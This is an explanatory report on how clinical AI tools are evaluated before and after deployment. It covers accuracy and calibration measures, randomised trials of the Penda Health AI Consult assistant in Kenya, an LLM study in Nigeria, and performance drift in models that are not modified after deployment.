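# Short and long-term evaluation of AI tools in clinical practice: what follow-up of deployed models has found

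## Clinical AI tools and how they are tested

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns found in large sets of past data to support patient care with predictions, scan readings, advice or draft documents. Hospitals, clinics and screening programmes use it to identify patients who are getting worse, find cancers on X-rays and write up consultations. Developers and hospitals usually test a tool before relying on it, but most of these tests are short. A test on stored cases typically takes minutes, a pilot takes weeks and a trial takes some months. The tool may then stay in use for years while the patients, staff and record system around it change.

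A tool is deployed once its output reaches clinicians or patients in routine care. A short evaluation tests the tool on stored cases, or in live care for days to a few months. A longitudinal evaluation measures the same tool, its users or its patients repeatedly over many months or years.

### Four kinds of tool

Risk-prediction models work inside the electronic patient record. They use data such as age, blood results and vital signs to estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will soon develop it. MUST-Plus, the subject of *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, estimates the risk of malnutrition for patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The number of variables differs greatly between models. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell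 and colleagues, 2023) covers hospital models that warn of clinical deterioration, a sudden worsening that can end in intensive care or death. One of these models used four to seven variables and another used 526.

Image readers are AI tools that analyse scans, photographs or video. Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms for signs of breast cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes its role in MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme. One radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

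Decision support from large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read notes and write advice, is newer. One example is AMIE, a research system from Google. In a 2026 trial with 107 patients who had a suspected inherited heart-muscle disease, cardiologists assessed cases with or without AMIE's help. Subspecialists who compared the assessments preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

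AI scribes record a visit, transcribe it and draft the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot is one commercial example. The main hazards are invented statements and omissions, such as a missing allergy.

Text written by an LLM is harder to evaluate than a predicted risk. The prediction can eventually be checked against a yes-or-no outcome, but a note or piece of advice has no single correct form, and an LLM may word it differently each time. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, reports that two physicians rating the same material commonly differ by 30 to 40% or more.

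### Measuring accuracy

An invented example illustrates the usual accuracy measures. A hospital runs a model that assigns each of 1,000 patients one of three risks of deteriorating, and 100 of the patients later deteriorate.

| Stated risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |

The hospital sets its alert threshold at a stated risk of 15%, so nurses receive alerts for the 200 patients in the top row. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of other patients who don't trigger an alert, here 760 of 900, or 84%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Lowering the threshold to 5% would also trigger alerts for patients in the middle row, which would raise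 sensitivity to 90% but lower PPV to 18%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The 100 patients who deteriorated and the 900 who did not form 90,000 such pairs. The deteriorating patient has the higher predicted risk in 60,300 pairs, the same risk in 21,400 and the lower risk in 8,300. Counting each tie as half a success gives 71,000 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

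Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients given a 30% risk deteriorate, and the other rows match in the same way. Suppose a second model doubles each risk, to 60%, 20% and 4%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.79. But the predicted risks now add up to 200 deteriorations when only 100 occur, and a doctor using the model would tell a patient in the top group that their risk is 60% when it is 30%. If the alert threshold stays at 15%, the middle group also triggers alerts, and nurses receive 500 instead of 200.

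*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year heart-disease risk that other researchers had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The models' AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham score. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while Framingham would select 206 because it overestimated risk.

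Statisticians summarise calibration in two numbers, the intercept and the slope. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with risks too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. When researchers in Innsbruck tested a coronary artery disease model from 18 other centres on 4,888 of their own patients, they found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high overall and too extreme.

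PPV also has a weakness: it depends on how common the disease is. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the example of a commercially available detector of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Studies for regulatory approval commonly use a sample in which about half the patients have the disease, and in such a sample about 95% of the detector's alerts would be correct. In a hospital where 3% of scans contain an unsuspected clot, 63% of the same software's alerts would be false alarms.

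Specialists disagree about whether the AUROC is misleadingly high when a disease is rare. Klontzas and colleagues think it is, because patients without the disease dominate the count. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, disagree because the AUROC measures ranking, and rarity does not change what a ranking is. The dispute matters less than it might, because both groups hold that an AUROC cannot establish whether a tool is clinically useful.

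### The stages of testing

Testing usually starts with stored data. For a risk model or an image reader, developers hold back some past cases and compare the tool's output with what happened. For an LLM, they often use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as items from medical licensing exams. These tests take minutes or hours to run and can establish basic competence, but they provide little evidence of how a tool will perform with real patients. A high benchmark score may also reflect memorization if the questions were in the model's training text.

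External validation tests the finished model on patients from another hospital or a later period. ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed on data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. Researchers later tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.91. The analysis can take only days, even if the records span years. Many products reach the market with little external validation. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* counted 36 commercial devices for analysing eye images, of which seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence and eight had a single validation study.

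In silent mode the tool runs on live patients and nobody sees its output. This exposes faults that don't show up in stored data, such as inputs that arrive late or an unworkable number of alerts. *The silent trial* describes how a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants fell from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The team traced the failure to changes in the age mix, the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format. After making corrections, they measured 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets. Smaller drops are common. Van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed deterioration models, four of which had results from both stored data and silent mode. All four did worse on at least one accuracy measure in silent mode. The median silent trial in their review lasted 3.5 months.

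A pilot shows a tool's output to a few clinicians, usually for weeks or a few months, and can reveal whether the tool fits their work. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease had matched specialists on stored images. But in Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, as Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recount in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*. Pilots are too small to determine whether patients do better.

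A randomised trial allocates patients, clinicians or whole hospitals by chance to care with or without the tool, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the tool. These trials are rarely long. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials in heart and stroke care. Among those that reported a follow-up time, the median was six months, and only 11 trials followed patients for a year or more. An older review across medicine, *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, covered 65 trials of prediction tools, with a median duration of 12 months and a median of 435 participants.

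Follow-up after deployment has no natural end, and it is the only stage that can detect a slow decline in performance. Developers and hospitals also neglect it more often than any other stage. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

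Few tools pass through all these stages in order. Fosset and colleagues would let a low-risk model with good external validation go straight from a feasibility test to monitored use. They would also retest a retrained model on stored data and in silent mode before it returns to clinical use, since a new version is in effect a new tool.

### Patient outcomes and surrogate outcomes

A patient outcome is one that matters directly to the patient, such as death, illness or disability. A surrogate outcome is a measure that researchers can obtain sooner and assume to stand for a patient outcome. Short trials rely on surrogates because patient outcomes are rare or slow to appear. Of the 31 trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 22 reported a significant benefit on the main measure, but only three of the 31 used a hard clinical endpoint (death, a new vascular event or recurrence of disease). The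 AMIE trial, which counted specialists' preferences, was among the other 28.

The best-studied surrogate is the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in colonoscopy, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. It stands in for interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Doctors know the ADR at the end of a day's procedures, whereas interval cancers take years to accumulate.

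*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is associated with about a 3% lower risk of interval cancer. Software that highlights polyps on the video screen raised the ADR from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this trial alongside one from China with a similar result. If each point of that gain lowered the risk by 3%, there would be roughly a third fewer interval cancers.

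The arithmetic may not hold, because the rule describes doctors working without AI, whose higher ADR may go with more careful examination in general. The software's extra finds may also be mostly tiny polyps that seldom become cancer, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 1,356 people at centres where doctors already found many adenomas. The software raised detection significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test. The gain came from tiny adenomas and meant more intensive follow-up under US guidelines. A tool could therefore improve the surrogate and add colonoscopies while preventing few cancers, and a trial that measured only the ADR would not detect this.

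### Three meanings of "does it last?"

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool's early results have lasted may be asking about the model, the clinicians or the patients, and the answers can differ.

To check whether the model itself stays accurate, analysts recalculate its AUROC and calibration on recent patients. This is necessary because hospital data change over time and a fixed model does not adapt. Analysts must also allow for label lag, the delay before a prediction can be checked, which is hours or days for deterioration and years for interval cancer.

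A tool can stay accurate while clinicians use it less well. In the invented hospital, suppose that nurses act on 50 of the 60 correct alerts in the first year but, tired of false alarms, on only 20 by the third. Sensitivity is still 60%, PPV 30% and the AUROC 0.79, but early treatment now reaches 20 of the 100 deteriorating patients, down from 50. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy may also slip without harm if clinicians have learned which of its predictions to override.

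Patients may also stop benefiting from a tool even if the model stays accurate and the nurses stay attentive. If ordinary care improves, staff would notice most of the 60 patients without the alerts, so the alerts add less each year. Tracking deaths after deployment cannot show whether this has happened, because the death rate might have changed in the same way without the tool. Measuring the benefit requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians do not have the tool, and hospitals seldom keep such a group once a tool is in general use.

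## From test scores to patient outcomes: language-model assistants in live care

An LLM that answers medical test questions correctly improves a patient's health only if its advice is also right for that patient and the clinician sees it in time and acts on it. The resulting action must also be better for the patient than what the clinician would have done without the advice.

In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect and started treatment. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home.

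The alert came from AI Consult, an LLM assistant at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor present, provide most of the care there. Researchers have evaluated AI Consult twice in live care, first by counting errors in the notes and then by following patients for two weeks.

### Where the chain can break

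Test scores for medical LLMs have risen quickly. OpenAI reports that its models' scores on HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. But most medical tests compare a model's answers with human opinion, not with what happened to patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs that a systematic review had collected. Of these, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those used guidelines or human judgement as the standard for a correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment knowledge that drew on real patients' outcomes.

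In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria that clinicians wrote. OpenAI's researchers defended this by showing that it agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 judgements about factual accuracy, each made by GPT-4.1 and two clinicians, and found that all three agreed in 3,380 cases. If those shared verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could range from 66.2%, if it was wrong in every disputed case, to 100%, if it was right in every one. The clinicians' accuracy would be 87.6% in the first scenario and 78.5% in the second. The agreement figures are the same in both, so they don't show how often the model is right. A test written for local conditions can have the same limit. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues,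 2026) compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 local cases, and panels of physicians rated the answers.

A written test question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas in a clinic the model has only what someone has typed. A team led by the University of Oxford gave members of the public medical scenarios and randomised them to use either an LLM or their usual sources to decide what care to seek. The LLMs could supply an accurate list of possible diagnoses (Ranji, *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). But according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the people who used them made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

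Clinicians may also disregard good advice or adopt bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. Physicians who reviewed the records found that the guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first draft was no longer present in the final version.

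Finally, many primary care patients have conditions that pass with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may change their outcomes only slightly. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers who later ran the AI Consult trial, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

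The earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background. When a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the plan unchanged.

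*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the roll-out of this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

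After a one-month induction period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors in history-taking fell by 32% and errors in ordering tests by 10%. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

These gains depended on persuading clinicians to use the advice. During the induction month the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could have been due to chance. The tool also ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have received. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda sped up the software, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The unresolved share then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the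 comparison group. The share of AI-group visits that triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% at the start to 35% by the end, so clinicians may have been learning from the alerts.

The physicians were rating notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fuller notes, especially for history-taking, where the effect was largest. Fuller notes probably don't explain all of it, because the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false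 one. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The evidence on patient outcomes was much weaker. Penda's staff telephoned patients eight days after the visit, and 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome recorded. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

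### The 2026 trial: better notes, similar outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' recovery as the main outcome. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

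The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

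The notes improved again. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it.

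The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or more likely to return, the raw comparison mixes that difference with the tool's effect. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

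| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

In this example the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool, because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failure is common. The statistical model in the real trial corrects for this by giving each clinic its own underlying failure rate. It does the same for each officer, so that a few busy officers with many failures don't dominate the result.

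The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is uncertain. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

### What clinicians did with the red alerts

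Working from the record, the panel's physicians also rated 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. They judged 918 safe and appropriate (494 definitely and 424 mostly), 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of these visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's decision about the advice justified in only 284 visits. Clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 visits, so many of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been to follow it in part. The main weakness was in how clinicians acted on the advice, even though this group's notes had improved.

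Specific decisions also differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. They spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, which is more than the 4 cents per patient that the LLM cost to run.

One explanation is that care at Penda left little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, and in 2019 and 2020 it had introduced simpler rule-based reminders. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year of the reminders' introduction. AI Consult might do more in clinics without such support, but neither study tested it there.

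### Why 14 days is a short horizon

Fourteen days is long enough to see whether a chest infection clears up or a patient needs to come back, but too short to see most of the harm that a missed chronic disease causes. The infant with the heart defect might have got over his cold within two weeks of being sent home, and his case could then have been recorded as a success in a phone call on day 14.

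The problem is larger for high blood pressure, which officers in the trial newly diagnosed in 285 patients and started treating in 59. Untreated high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms for years before leading to strokes, heart attacks and kidney disease, so the other 226 patients would mostly have felt no different on day 14 whether or not the officer had made the right decision. The same is true of diabetes, which officers diagnosed in 65 patients and began treating in 49, because damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves takes years to appear.

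Longer follow-up of the same patients would only partly solve this. Just 136 of the 9,347 were over 55, so strokes and heart attacks would be rare for many years. A trial aimed at chronic disease would need to recruit and follow older patients or people who already have high blood pressure or diabetes.

### How many patients a trial would need

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size, with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

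n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the term in square brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives about 10,800 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 73,000 per group. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many patients.

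Clustering increases the required sample sizes further. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than one patient from each of 90 officers. Agweyu and colleagues assumed clustering would multiply the required sample by 1.5.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | Patients per group with clustering |
|---|---|---|
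| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 43,000 | 64,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The trial's designers planned for a halving of failures, as in the first row, and aimed for 9,000 patients in total to allow for dropouts. The estimated effect, five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, matches the second row. With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

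The third row is a 13% relative reduction, which one might expect from the 2025 study if treatment failures fell in the same proportion as treatment errors. Even that may be optimistic, because most errors that physicians find in notes have no visible consequence. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, while treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial.

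Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

### A Nigerian study with doctors in the room

In both Penda studies, physicians judged the quality of care from the written record, so they could not see symptoms that the clinician had overlooked or decided not to write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study to address this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

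Each of 660 patients saw a community health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and then wrote a revised plan. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which came after the feedback. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, so they could check some decisions against the results.

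The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference well within the range of chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that included tests of no clinical use rose slightly.

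The laboratory results were mixed. After the feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. About 11% of the patients the researchers screened for anaemia had it, so the added tests found it less often than testing everyone with symptoms would have.

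The quality of the advice is part of the explanation. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful advice. Incomplete notes were only a small part of the explanation. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's own description of the symptoms, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

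Three academic doctors also reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after the feedback. The academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The on-site physicians, rating plans for the same patients, saw no clear difference. Much of this disagreement came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics gave more credit to the extra care the LLM had suggested. Abaluck and colleagues leave open who was right. The academics had more training, but the physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work.

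The physicians were an imperfect standard for comparison, since they did not order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The study also had no follow-up, so it can show whether plans became more like a physician's but not whether anyone's health would have improved.

### Are better decisions enough?

If outcome trials need more than 100,000 patients, researchers may have to judge these tools by process measures, which record what clinicians do rather than what happens to patients. Agweyu and colleagues see a case for this in primary care, where deaths and hospital admissions are rare and an assistant that comments on every kind of visit has no single disease by which to judge it. They argue that better notes and plans may eventually improve health. The tool is also cheap, and the trial found no sign of harm, although it was too small to rule out rare harms.

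Patient-reported outcomes can be misleading too. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They suggest that patients were judging whether they got the treatment they wanted. A clinician who stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore appear to be doing worse on this measure.

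Kaul and Khurshid counter that intermediate measures have misled medicine before. Randomised trials with long follow-up showed that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer was less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Kaul and Khurshid would keep intermediate measures but want researchers to estimate how much each one contributes to patients' health.

The two LLM trials give their argument some support. At Penda, the rated quality of the notes rose, but prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not detectably change. Clinicians there could copy text from the LLM's suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in care. In Kano, judges who had met the patient rated the same plans differently from judges who had not.

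A process measure is a reasonable substitute for a patient outcome when trials have shown that changing the measure changes the outcome. Starting treatment for high blood pressure meets that standard, because trials have shown that treatment prevents strokes. Researchers could count within weeks how many patients start treatment, and check their blood pressure within months. No comparable evidence links a panel's rating of a clinical note to a patient's health. AI Consult showed no benefit on the stronger measure, starting treatment. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 of 132 started treatment in the AI group and 36 of 153 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

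## How a fixed model's accuracy changes as hospital data change

The Penda trial enrolled patients for less than three months, so the clinics, their patients and their record system had little time to change. Over several years, laboratories buy new analysers, doctors adopt new treatments and managers redesign nursing forms, while a risk model's code can stay the same. These changes can cause drift, which is a change over time in the data that reach a model or in how those data relate to the outcome.

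### Kinds of drift

Let X be a patient's inputs, such as age, pulse and blood results, and Y the outcome, such as whether the patient deteriorates. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. It equals P(X) × P(Y | X), the frequency of the inputs multiplied by the chance of the outcome for patients with those inputs. It also equals P(Y) × P(X | Y), the frequency of the outcome multiplied by the frequency of the inputs among patients with that outcome.

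A risk model uses past records to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given patient data X. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) set out the views of an expert group that the UK medicines regulator convened. They call a change in P(X) covariate drift, a change in P(Y) target drift, and a change in P(Y | X) concept drift.

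In the invented hospital from the start of this report, the model puts 200 of 1,000 patients at 30% risk of deteriorating, 300 at 10% and 500 at 2%, and nurses receive alerts for the 30% group. The table shows how differently the same model performs after each of three separate changes at the hospital.

| Change at the hospital | What shifts | Observed risk in the 30%, 10% and 2% groups | Alerts | AUROC |
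|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 30%, 10%, 2% | 200 | 0.79 |
| The 30% group grows to 400 patients and the 2% group shrinks to 300 | P(X) | 30%, 10%, 2% | 400 | 0.75 |
| Deterioration becomes twice as common, with the same mix of patients as before among those who deteriorate and among those who don't | P(Y) | 49%, 20%, 4% | 244 | 0.79 |
| A new treatment halves the risk in the 30% group | P(Y given X) | 15%, 10%, 2% | 200 | 0.72 |

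When the hospital admits more high-risk patients, the model's predicted risks are still correct, but nurses get twice as many alerts. The AUROC also drops because fewer patients are easy to recognise as low-risk, so a lower AUROC doesn't prove that a model has got worse. When deterioration becomes twice as common, the AUROC doesn't change, but a patient with a predicted risk of 30% now has an actual risk of 49%. The new treatment worsens both the AUROC and the accuracy of the predicted risks.

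Real changes often combine these effects. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease less common and also made infected people less likely to die. Equipment can cause drift even when the patients stay the same. In another of their examples, a software update to mammography machines altered the images, and an unmodified AI reader then recalled about three times as many women for further tests. A new disease definition changes the outcome being predicted, so a model trained on one definition of sepsis may do badly in a hospital that uses another.

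Changes in how staff work also change the data. Suppose a deterioration model uses blood lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen. If the laboratory takes longer to report, the model may have to run without the result. The meaning of a result can change too. If doctors order the test only for patients who worry them, having a result is itself a warning sign, and the model will use it. Once the hospital adds lactate to a standard order set, a bundle of tests that doctors request together, nearly every patient has a result and having one is no longer a warning sign.

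Hospitals commonly reach an LLM through a vendor's servers, so the model itself can change when the vendor replaces one version with another. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 answered questions from a radiology training exam and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when asked again several months later. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since an LLM can answer the same question differently on the same day. Keeping one version avoids unexpected updates, but the LLM's knowledge then stays fixed while guidelines change, so advice that was right one year can be wrong the next.

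### Four systems followed without modification

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their inputs, alert thresholds or purpose during that time.

System A estimated the risk that a ward patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, using laboratory results and other structured records. System D used measurements from CT and MRI scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. The four systems made about 1.8 million predictions in total.

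Kopanitsa compared each system's accuracy before deployment, in the first six months of use, and in the months after that. Each cell below gives the three values in that order.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
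| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: scan-based risk | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In systems A and B, the AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the drop in slope. One reason is that the AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it can stay level while the predicted risks become too high or too low.

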